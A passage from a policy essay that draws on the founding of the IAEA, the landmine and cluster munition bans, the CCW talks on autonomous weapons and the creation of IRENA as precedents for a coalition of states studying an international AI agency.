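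The draft covered inspections only briefly. It allowed the agency some control over the help it gave but did not list inspection among its functions. A state's only duty on joining was to pay its share of the budget, which Fischer said was still true forty years later. A state that never asked the agency for help did not have to admit inspectors.

### From eight to twelve

The eight had planned to collect written comments, revise the text and then invite other countries to sign, without negotiating with anyone else. The agency would start work once eight states had ratified, including any three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. This rule was sensible because it ensured that some leading nuclear states would be members without letting any one of them block the agency. By contrast, any of the 44 states named in the 1996 test ban treaty can keep it from entering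 into force by not ratifying it.

The plan met strong opposition in the General Assembly. On 22 August 1955 the eight had sent their draft to 84 governments, many of which complained that they had too little say in writing it. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, note that Burma and India had already objected a year earlier to the absence of Asian and Latin American states from the talks. Indonesia's delegate now warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots". The eight responded by promising a conference at which all prospective members could discuss and amend the final text.

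By then the Soviet Union had changed its mind. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered the future agency 50 kilograms of fissile material. Fischer thinks agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Moscow saw a chance for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy. The American decision to proceed without the Soviets probably mattered too, since Moscow could no longer prevent an agency by staying away.

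A joint technical study kept the United States and the Soviet Union in contact. In November 1954 the United States had suggested that experts examine how states might divert material from power stations to weapons, a question that also worried Moscow. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia met in Geneva the following August. Isidor Rabi, who led the American team, found the Soviets unenthusiastic about inspection, but they did not deny that it could work. Five weeks later the Soviet government accepted the draft statute as a basis for negotiation and asked for an agency with its own inspectors. The U.S. State Department account suggests that the Geneva talks may have helped change the Soviet position. The meeting was the closest thing to a feasibility study in the IAEA's early history.

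Moscow then proposed that the eight meet with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. The United States did not want to lose the initiative, so it sent its own invitations in October and added India and Brazil. In December 1955 the Assembly unanimously welcomed the larger group and the planned conference.

### The bargain over the board

The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Wadsworth (1956), who led the American delegation, described the eighteen sessions in a confidential report to Dulles. The United States opened with a long list of revisions, which became the basis for most of the discussion. The delegates agreed on most provisions unanimously and settled several others by nine votes to three, with the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India in the minority. These three newcomers could therefore argue over the text, but the original eight states and Brazil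 could outvote them.

Board membership was the hardest issue. India and the Soviet Union wanted to distribute the seats by region. The five uranium producers in the group (Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Portugal and South Africa) were just as determined to keep their privileged position. The United States wanted a majority of technically qualified members. The delegates suspended the formal sessions in March to bargain in private, and India eventually came up with a formula that combined technical strength with geography.

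The formula divided the world into eight regions. The five countries most advanced in atomic technology would have seats on the board, and so would the most advanced country in each region without one of those five. The delegates understood the first five to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, and the others to be Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Belgium and Portugal would take turns in one seat, and Czechoslovakia and Poland in another. Western states added a seat for a supplier of technical assistance, in practice a Scandinavian country, and a tenth elected seat, which brought the board to 23 members.

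India thought the additions gave Western Europe too much weight, and it abstained on the formula, which it had largely devised. Fischer found India's design still in use in the 1990s, when the board had grown to 35 members.

The United States gave up less in the bargain than the larger board suggests. Wadsworth calculated that at least 13 of the 23 members would side with Washington on important questions. The twelve drafting states also favored themselves. Nine could expect a continuous seat, and the other three a seat every second term. Such an advantage may be a good reason for states to join a study group on AI early, but it also gives states outside the group good reason to distrust the result.

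### India's objections to safeguards

Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections an agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The eight had dealt with them only in general terms. In 1956 the United States proposed detailed rules, modelled on its own agreements with countries that received American nuclear assistance. The agency would be able to examine the designs of nuclear plants, demand operating records and send inspectors, who would have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. Any state that wanted the agency's help would have to accept these rules.

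India opposed the rules on three points, according to Wadsworth. It wanted the agency's powers to come from the agreement the agency signed with each recipient instead of from the statute, so the agency would have had to negotiate its powers case by case. India did not want to account for natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own CIRUS reactor. It also wanted to keep in India any plutonium that its approved projects did not need, whereas the draft let the agency demand that plutonium for safekeeping.

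France also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, but the majority rejected most of India's demands. India did secure a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those relevant to the particular project.

The argument resumed at the conference that autumn. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who spoke for India, said the plutonium clause would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that received help. He also objected that safeguards would apply to each later generation of nuclear material, so a country that took help once, at the start of its programme, would never be free of inspectors. Several developing countries compared the system to colonialism. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise on plutonium, and the conference kept most of the other rules.

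India had a fair point that inspections were unequal, since they applied to countries that needed help while those with their own uranium and technology could avoid them. But India's remedy would have weakened the agency for everyone without bringing the nuclear powers under inspection.

### The conference and the link to the UN

The conference opened on 20 September 1956 at UN headquarters in New York. The UN supplied the building and staff, but the conference was legally a meeting of the participating states, not of the UN. The twelve states had also drafted its rules of procedure, which required amendments to reach the organisers by 2 October and win two-thirds support. These rules protected their draft statute from major changes.

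States outside the drafting group still had some influence. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, found that about half of the amendments put to a vote passed, and that most proposals came from these states. Indonesia and Pakistan won the General Conference the right to discuss anything within the statute's scope, by 76 votes to none, and the right to decide matters that the board referred to it, by 63 to 1. The board kept nearly all its power over inspections, and the General Conference could send back a budget it disliked but not rewrite it.

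Eighty-two states took part in the conference, though histories often give the number as 81. They adopted the statute on 23 October, 70 of them signed it three days later, and 81 had signed within three months. Even with this many states, the conference was not universal, because the United States had invited only members of the UN and its specialized agencies, which kept out the People's Republic of China. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and joined the IAEA only in 1984.

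The statute took effect on 29 July 1957, after 26 states had ratified it, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017) confirms. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission of the twelve drafters and six states the conference had elected negotiated the relationship agreement with the UN. The agreement entered into force on 17 November, almost four years after Eisenhower's speech.

Governments had disagreed about how closely to tie the agency to the UN. Western states wanted an independent agency, partly to keep disputes over colonialism and South Africa out of it. The Soviet Union wanted it under the Security Council, where it had a veto, and developing countries preferred the General Assembly. As a compromise, the agency had to report to both bodies. It also had to consider recommendations from UN bodies, but Wadsworth stressed that it did not have to take direction from them.

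### Inspections after 1968

By the time the IAEA opened, most of its original purpose had disappeared. *Looking back*, Fischer's article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, concludes that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind and that by 1957 none was likely to be achieved soon. The planned bank of fissile material never worked. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 between 1952 and 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700.

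The clearing house did little better, because countries that wanted a reactor could go directly to a supplier. Many members of the US Congress preferred direct deals, since these let them choose who received American material. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear agreements with 42 countries, which left the agency with few transactions to supervise.

Safeguards therefore developed slowly. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the United States made the agency responsible in 1962 for inspections under existing and future US bilateral agreements. These agreements covered particular plants and shipments of fuel, so a country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and build another with its own technology without inspection.

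The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of this gap. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined it agreed to safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, and from 1970, agreements under the treaty became the most common reason for the agency to inspect. The statute already contained a legal basis for this, almost by accident. At the 1956 conference, Thailand, apparently with American encouragement, had proposed letting any state request agency inspections of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought it naive to expect any government to do so, and the committee that tidied up the text did not work out who would pay.

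The clause was useful only because the political situation had changed. France and China had acquired nuclear weapons, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from doing the same. Even then, the treaty did not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, though they later volunteered some of their civilian plants for them. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that the system also had serious gaps among the countries it did cover.

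### The precedent applied to AI

If a group of middle powers, states with diplomatic weight but without the leading AI companies, tried to repeat what the eight did, its first problem would be the lack of a sponsor. The United States proposed the IAEA, recruited the drafters, wrote most of the revisions and sent out the invitations. Today it rejects any global scheme to control AI.

The group would also have much less to offer. The eight had uranium, reactors and expertise, which gave countries that wanted them a reason to accept conditions. Middle powers cannot offer access to leading AI models that belong to American and Chinese companies. Some do have a position in the supply of advanced chips similar to Belgium's or South Africa's in uranium. The Netherlands, for instance, has the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But a study group would need several such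 states willing to use this leverage against the wishes of their largest customers and allies.

Without the sponsor and the supplies, a decision to go ahead puts less pressure on states that refuse to join. The Soviet Union had reason to fear that an American-led agency would shape the world's nuclear industry without it. The United States and China have less to fear from an AI agency that includes none of the leading developers.

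Verification would also be harder for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and producing either takes large industrial plants. Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them. Data centres and chips are easier to count, but an inspector cannot learn from the count what a model can do or whether its developer controls it. The Council of Presidents' panel on AGI conceded that nuclear energy is easier to govern than AI.

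The most serious difference, though, is who would have to accept inspections. The IAEA mostly checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them. An agency concerned with loss of control over AI would have to inspect the countries and companies furthest ahead in AI, whereas neither the statute nor the 1968 treaty required the nuclear powers to accept inspections. If the agency inspected only poorer states that wanted help with AI, it would repeat the inequality India complained about and miss most of the danger.

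Supporters of the model can reply that these objections ask too much of a first step. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant thing about the talks was that they succeeded, in the middle of the Cold War and on a subject close to each side's security. The founders went ahead without knowing how to verify an agreement. There were grave doubts about whether effective safeguards were technically possible, and an American task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. When the two leading powers later wanted wider inspections, an agency with staff and a legal mandate already existed. The Arms Control Association credits Eisenhower's programme with producing the IAEA, the concept of safeguards and the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, while acknowledging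 that it also helped some countries' military programmes.

This is a good argument for founding an agency with modest duties and room to grow. It is weaker if the danger is close, because twelve years passed between the statute and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the panel's members thought AGI might well arrive within a decade. The argument also depends on both the United States and the Soviet Union having been members from the start.

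A committee that only wants to study an AI agency could more easily copy the Geneva meeting of August 1955. The governments that sent experts there agreed only that they needed to know whether inspectors could detect the diversion of nuclear material. They had not agreed on what the agency should do, and the Soviet Union had not yet accepted the draft statute. Willing states could ask American and Chinese experts a similarly narrow question about AI, such as whether outsiders can verify how a company uses a large data centre, without first asking either government to support an agency.

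## The landmine and cluster munition bans: treaties made without the largest military powers

The United States sponsored the IAEA, but in 1997 a group of mostly middle-sized states banned anti-personnel mines without the United States, Russia or China. They did so fourteen months after Canada's foreign minister proposed a deadline for the treaty. Many of the same states used the same method to ban cluster munitions in 2008, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area.

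Both groups of states convened themselves. They left a forum where a few military powers could block any text, wrote their treaties elsewhere and then brought them to the UN. The treaties greatly changed the conduct of the states that joined, but had a smaller and less certain effect on those that did not. Five countries bordering Russia or Belarus have since left the mine ban. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons now have to decide whether to leave the same forum again.

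### The mines protocol of May 1996

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, and its parties decide by consensus. The original protocol on mines had weak rules and did not apply to civil wars, such as those in Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, where armies and rebels laid huge numbers of mines.

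The parties agreed on an amended protocol on 3 May 1996, after three rounds of talks. It covered civil wars and required every anti-personnel mine to be detectable with a metal detector. At least 90 per cent of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days. Armies could still use mines without a self-destruct mechanism in fenced and guarded areas, and governments could postpone the main technical rules for nine years. The protocol is still in force, and its parties hold a conference every year, as the United Nations' *Final document* from one of them records.

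About 40 governments already wanted a complete ban by then, but under the consensus rule they could only get what Russia, China, India and other states that relied on mines would accept. Campaigners considered this a poor result after two years of work. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations had founded in 1992, had used the talks to find out which governments supported it, and began to meet them separately.

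### Canada's one-year deadline

Canada invited the pro-ban governments to a conference in Ottawa that October. The organisers sent out a draft declaration in advance, and only states that supported it could participate fully. Fifty states did so, and another 24 came as observers.

On the last day, 5 October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. There was no agreed text, and he had consulted hardly any of the governments represented there. Some diplomats were annoyed, but they could not easily object in public to a ban they had just endorsed.

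Two months later the UN General Assembly voted 156 to none, with 10 abstentions, to call for a legally binding ban. The resolution did not specify where states should negotiate the ban. The United States, which had sponsored it, chose the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because Russia and China were members and would have to be part of any agreement there. But the Conference also works by consensus, and it never started negotiations on mines. Britain and France also preferred the Conference until elections in the spring of 1997 brought in new governments that joined the Canadian process.

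Austria wrote the draft treaty, which banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Representatives of 111 governments discussed it in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 governments met near Bonn in April to discuss verification. Attending did not commit governments to anything, so those that were unsure about a ban could follow the work and comment on the text.

Governments made the commitment in Brussels in June by signing a declaration that named the treaty's essential elements: a comprehensive ban, the destruction of existing mines, and international help with clearance. The declaration also confirmed the December deadline and sent the Austrian draft to a final conference in Oslo. By the end of the Brussels meeting 97 states had signed, and only signatories could negotiate as full participants in Oslo.

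The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 under Jacob Selebi, a South African diplomat. Its rules allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance if delegates could not agree. The United States had decided to take part only two weeks earlier. It demanded an exception for the mines in Korea, a nine-year delay for some obligations, a definition that would exclude the anti-personnel mines it packs together with anti-tank mines, and a right to leave the treaty during a war.

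The other delegations in Oslo could reject this list, whereas under a consensus rule they would have had to accept much of it or go home without a treaty. When the Americans asked for more time, Selebi gave them one day, and they then withdrew their proposals. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September without needing a vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. A few days later the General Assembly invited all other states to join, by 142 votes to none, with 18 abstentions. The treaty took effect in March 1999.

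### Cluster munitions, 2007 to 2008

The next attempt followed Israel's war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, which left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon. That November, the parties to the CCW failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, and Norway announced that it would hold a conference of its own.

Forty-nine governments came to Oslo in February 2007. All but Japan, Poland and Romania endorsed a declaration to ban, by the end of 2008, cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". The phrase did not settle which weapons it covered, which probably helped bring in states with large stocks. Meetings in Lima and Vienna drew more governments. Governments then had to endorse another declaration, made in Wellington in February 2008, to join the final negotiations.

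In Dublin, 107 states adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008. Britain had arrived hoping to keep some of its cluster munitions, but the prime minister, Gordon Brown, gave them up during the conference. In return, Britain and other American allies got a provision that lets members take part in military operations with countries that still use the weapons. Many campaigners saw this as a serious gap. Ninety-four states signed the treaty in December.

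The United States and other states with large stockpiles then tried to get a weaker agreement through the CCW. Their 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed most newer ones. About 50 states objected that it would undermine the Dublin treaty, and this time the supporters of a ban used the consensus rule to block the text.

### The method behind both treaties

A small core group of states did most of the work on each treaty. The group for mines included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Mexico, Norway and South Africa, and the group for cluster munitions included Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Members took turns hosting meetings, and one could draft while another lobbied its region. The mix of regions made it hard to dismiss either treaty as a European project, a charge the eight drafters of the IAEA statute faced in 1955.

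Under the declarations, a government that rejected the aim could not negotiate as a full participant, so it had little chance to weaken the text. This was not entirely fair to states with real security objections, and it made it easier for them to say later that the treaty was not theirs. But any government could join by accepting the published terms, so the organisers did not choose the participants.

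The deadlines worked because they were short and public. A government that wanted to delay had to explain what it would do with the extra time, and ministers knew when their own citizens would ask whether they had signed. The voting rules had a similar effect, even though the final text never went to a vote, because delegations that expected to lose had a reason to settle for small changes.

Campaigners had closer access than they usually get in arms talks. The mine campaign attended the Oslo conference as an observer and could speak there, as could the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose surgeons had treated thousands of mine victims. The campaign's national branches lobbied their governments, and it publicly named the delegations trying to weaken the text. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 1997, when many governments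 had not yet decided whether to sign.

Neither treaty created an agency, which limits how far they can serve as a model for an AI agency. The mine ban has a small support unit in Geneva, and the treaty's member states report on their own stocks and minefields. They can send a fact-finding mission to a member they suspect of cheating, but they have never done so. The treaties' founders could move fast partly because they avoided the questions of budget, staff and inspections that a feasibility study for an AI agency would have to answer. They also had a simple demand that people in every country could understand.

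### Stockpiles and casualties

The mine ban had 166 parties at its peak in 2025. According to the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by researchers linked to the campaign, the parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 30 countries have finished clearing their minefields. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines has practically ended, and the number of countries producing them has fallen from over 50 to about a dozen.

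The cluster munitions treaty has fewer members, a little over 110. By the end of 2023, they had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets.

The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to judge. The Monitor recorded about 9,200 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and fewer than 3,500 in 2013, even though reporting had improved. The treaty and the clearance money that came with it account for some of the decline, but the end of wars in Angola, Cambodia and elsewhere must have helped a lot too. Casualties then rose with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Ukraine and Myanmar and with armed groups' use of homemade mines, which no treaty among states can control directly. The Monitor counted 6,279 casualties in 2024, almost half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which had not joined the treaty.

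Recorded cluster munition casualties rose from 149 in 2021 to 1,172 in 2022, most of them in Ukraine. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

### The states that stayed outside

Supporters of both treaties have long argued that a strong norm also restrains governments that never signed. The United States is their best example. Apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, it has not used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. It stopped producing them in 1997 and has spent more than $5 billion on mine clearance and related work abroad since 1993. But it banned mine exports in 1992, before the landmine treaty existed, so some of this restraint has other causes.

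American policy has also changed with each president. Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to Korea in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden nevertheless approved sending such mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the ban. He had been supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions since July 2023. The norm against these weapons seems to have made them politically harder to approve in Washington, but not enough to stop their use in a major war.

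China has moved slightly closer to the mine ban treaty. It keeps a stockpile and still reserves the right to produce mines, but since 2005 it has voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the treaty. Chinese officials put the stockpile at under five million mines in 2014. The Monitor had earlier estimated 110 million, but based on so little evidence that nobody can say how much of the difference comes from China destroying mines.

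The norm against these weapons has failed most clearly with Russia. There is little sign that it influenced Russian commanders, whose forces have laid anti-personnel mines across Ukraine on a vast scale since 2022 and have fired cluster munitions into towns from the first days of the invasion.

The treaties worked mainly through their members. This did considerable good, because a mine that Mozambique or Belgium destroys can't injure anyone, whatever Russia does. An AI agreement without the leading developers would bring much less of this benefit.

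### Withdrawals from 2025

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that Russia uses these weapons freely and that Lithuania needed every means of defence. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined, so leaving also brought Lithuania into line with its neighbours.

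The mine ban lost more members. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving it, and Finland followed in April. All five cited the threat from Russia (Le Poidevin, Reuters). They have long borders with Russia or its ally Belarus and relatively small armies, and mines would slow an invasion until help arrived. They also argued that they should not give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

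| Country | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 February 2026 |

A member can leave the landmine treaty six months after giving notice, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends. The United States had wanted to loosen this rule in Oslo. Because of the rule, Ukraine could not legally withdraw while at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

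Opponents of the withdrawals fear that each one will make the next easier. They can point to Norway, which also borders Russia and has stayed in. But Norway's border is short, and the Baltic governments' reasons are serious. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, when its relations with Russia were much better. The five states left because Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, had never joined and had started a war, and different treaty terms could not have changed that.

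### Autonomous weapons and the decision of November 2026

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have put the CCW back in the situation it faced in 1996. Its parties have discussed these weapons since 2014. They set up a formal expert group at their fifth review conference in 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

The CCW's sixth review conference, in December 2021, failed to agree on negotiations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and a few others of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage". According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a campaigner called the CCW a dead end and suggested that willing states agree first and then pressure the rest, as they had with mines. Diplomats cited in Anews' *No clear mandate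 for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) countered that a ban would be of little use if the dozens of countries that signed it did not make the weapons.

Support for a treaty has grown since then. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Delegates were still repeating that appeal two years later, according to the UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, and that November 156 voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), asked the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". A year later, 163 states supported a call to negotiate.

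None of these votes bound the CCW, where even routine business had become difficult. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reported that the parties shortened their 2025 meeting to 31 minutes. The expert group completed its report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) described the report as "significantly watered down", though it also reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

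The seventh review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Russia led the resistance. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*, an AFP report. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

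The parties agreed to start drafting an international instrument, which they had not done in more than ten years of talks, but postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. Press reports that they put the matter off until 2028 are therefore only partly right. The expert group now has two years to write the instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, explained the decision at the closing press briefing, which Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) covers. She called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by then.

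Under the new mandate, the parties must still develop the instrument by consensus, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account based on The Guardian's reporting. Russia or the United States can therefore block a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026. The account leaves it unclear how solid the majority is. It lists European and NATO states among those that support a new protocol or are open to one, but puts Britain, France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. About 100 states at the conference wanted binding rules soon, well below the 163 in the General Assembly, where a yes vote commits a government to much less.

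Governments that don't want to wait could convene their own negotiations, as Canada and Norway did. The chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a separate treaty this way if the CCW failed, Le Poidevin reported. Governments could also take a treaty to the General Assembly. Iran, North Korea and Syria used a consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, but its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

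The case for leaving the CCW is weaker for autonomous weapons than it was for mines. Many of the states that signed the mine ban in Ottawa had mines to destroy and minefields to clear, so the treaty did some good even without Russia. Most of the states that want rules on autonomous weapons don't build them, and the war in Ukraine has convinced several European governments that they will need such weapons. A treaty could still stop its members from buying autonomous weapons and might make using them more embarrassing for other states, as the mine ban did for a time for the United States. The November decision also gives hesitant governments an excuse to stay in the CCW until 2028, since they can say that work on an instrument has begun.

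Four of the seven sponsors of the November proposal (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) belonged to the core group on cluster munitions, and Belgium belonged to the core group on mines. These five states would be natural candidates for a Committee of the Willing on AI, because their diplomats know how to run this kind of process.

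## Two campaigns for a new environmental agency: one founded, one abandoned

The mine and cluster munition bans created no agency, but in January 2009, 75 states founded the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on wind, solar and other renewable power. They founded it outside the UN and without the United States, Russia, China, India or Brazil. Two years earlier, 46 states had called for a UN Environment Organization, which the same five countries opposed and the UN never created.

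The two campaigns are useful to compare because they had much in common. Nearly all European governments supported the environment organisation, and many of them were also early members of IRENA. For several years Germany's environment ministry held IRENA back, partly because it did not want to campaign for two new organisations at once.

### Scheer's agency and the German options study

The idea of an international body for renewable energy came up at a UN conference in Nairobi in 1981. Developing countries wanted industrialised countries to commit money and share technical information, and wanted an organisation to monitor whether this happened. The industrialised countries refused. Oil prices then fell, and most governments lost interest.

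Hermann Scheer, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, revived the idea in 1990 by proposing a solar energy agency within the UN that would do for renewables what the IAEA had done for nuclear power. Austria took the proposal to the General Assembly, and the Secretary-General set up a group whose suggestions included an agency. But the committee preparing the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro kept it off the agenda. Scheer blamed a general resistance to renewables, existing organisations that feared competition, and governments already unhappy with existing UN bodies.

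For *IRENA and Germany's Foreign Renewable Energy Policy* (2013), Roehrkasten and Westphal interviewed almost twenty people involved in what followed. They report that Scheer changed his plan around 2000 and now wanted an agency outside the UN, started by a coalition of the willing, because he thought the UN's habit of consensus would let single states block it.

In 2002 Scheer and a Green colleague, Hans-Josef Fell, got the agency into the German government's coalition agreement, but the government did little about it. According to Roehrkasten and Westphal, the Green environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, was reluctant to promote a project so closely associated with a Social Democrat, and his ministry was aiming for a UN Environment Organization. A member of Trittin's staff gave the trade magazine photovoltaik (2008) a simpler reason: enough international organisations already seemed to be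 working on renewables.

The ministry commissioned a long study of the options, which was published in 2005. The researchers compared a new intergovernmental organisation, a mandate for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to coordinate the work, and a looser partnership. They asked how well each could advise governments and companies, support research and training, inform the public and provide finance. They rated a new organisation best but doubted that governments would agree to one, so they recommended a partnership instead. Germany had already started one in 2004, a policy network called REN21.

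This is close to the kind of feasibility study a Committee of the Willing would write, except that a single ministry paid for it. Its judgement of what would work best held up much better than its political forecast, since 75 states signed a treaty less than four years later. The forecast may well have been right for 2005, because Germany had avoided the subject of an agency at a large renewables conference in Bonn the year before.

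In its own chronology, IRENA nevertheless credits the Bonn conference with supporting the agency. Van de Graaf notes in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance* that the political declaration, which 154 countries adopted, did not mention the agency. The support came from a forum of 310 members of parliament from 67 countries, which Scheer chaired alongside the conference.

### Why Germany left the UN route

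After the 2005 election, Social Democrats ran the ministries for the environment, development and foreign affairs, so Scheer had easier access to the ministers he needed. The economics ministry, led by a conservative, disliked the idea but did not obstruct it.

Germany then had another setback at the UN, in the Commission on Sustainable Development, which discussed energy in 2006 and 2007. Speaking for the European Union, Germany proposed renewable energy targets with deadlines and a procedure for reviewing progress. Gulf states led by Saudi Arabia blocked the proposals. In May 2007 the chair offered a final text without targets or a review procedure, and the EU and Switzerland rejected it.

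Roehrkasten and Westphal treat this failure as the point when the environment ministry stopped seeking agreement among all UN members and approached like-minded governments. Van de Graaf dates the new approach to January 2007, before the session began. By either date, the ministry had seen efforts on renewables fail at the UN several times, starting with a summit in Johannesburg in 2002.

Germany could also have worked through the International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrialised countries founded in 1974 to deal with oil shortages. The IEA had studied renewables for decades. But it admitted only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and many German, Danish and Spanish campaigners regarded it as a lobby for fossil fuels and nuclear power. Its forecasts for wind power gave them some evidence for this. In 1998 the IEA predicted 47.7 gigawatts worldwide by 2020, but the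 world reached that figure in 2004. In 2002 it raised the forecast to 104 gigawatts, which the world passed in 2008.

Commercial interests probably mattered too. Seven of the ten largest wind turbine makers in 2007 came from Germany, Denmark or Spain. Van de Graaf argues that states set up a competing organisation when they believe others have captured the existing one and when they are strong enough to build another. Claude Mandil, who ran the IEA until 2007, told him this was a bad idea because an agency for one type of energy ends up lobbying for it.

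### Envoys, workshops and a statute

Germany appointed three former ambassadors as special envoys to find out whether an agency had enough support. Together they consulted 22 governments in Africa, Asia and the Americas. African governments were the most favourable, while in Asia only South Korea showed clear interest. Karsten Sach, a senior official at the environment ministry, talked to the EU governments.

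Germany expected some EU members to object, so it did not wait for a common European position. This offended several of them, according to *German Conference Promotes International Renewable Energy Agency Proposal* (2008), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in Berlin. But it also allowed Germany to negotiate with other countries without first negotiating a consensus in Brussels.

The first preparatory conference met in Berlin on 10 and 11 April 2008. IRENA counts 170 participants from 60 countries. The American diplomats counted 53 official participants and five countries, including the United States, that sent only observers. They reported that Germany planned to found the agency that year whether or not the major developed countries supported it.

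Delegates from developing countries wanted one place where they could get advice on renewables, and many pointed out that the IEA was closed to them. China asked for permanent seats on the board, which all the others opposed. It also asked whether it would receive more technology if it paid higher dues. After the conference, Denmark and Spain joined Germany in lobbying for the agency.

Governments began with draft statutes and a list of possible tasks, which the consultancy adelphi had helped the German government produce. Adelphi also wrote background papers for two workshops in Berlin on 30 June and 1 July, where delegates from 44 countries split into two groups. One group discussed tasks and agreed that the agency would tell members where to find money but would not fund projects itself. The other agreed on an assembly, a council and a secretariat, and on admitting as many states as possible,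 IRENA reports. Germany had originally had a smaller group of enthusiastic states in mind.

The governments also left out standard-setting, the task most likely to deter states from joining. Scheer had wanted the agency to develop standards and norms. The German government promised instead that the agency would write no regulations and would offer its services only when members asked for them. Some delegations had environmental concerns about biofuels and large dams, so the text, which covers all forms of renewable energy, requires their use to be sustainable.

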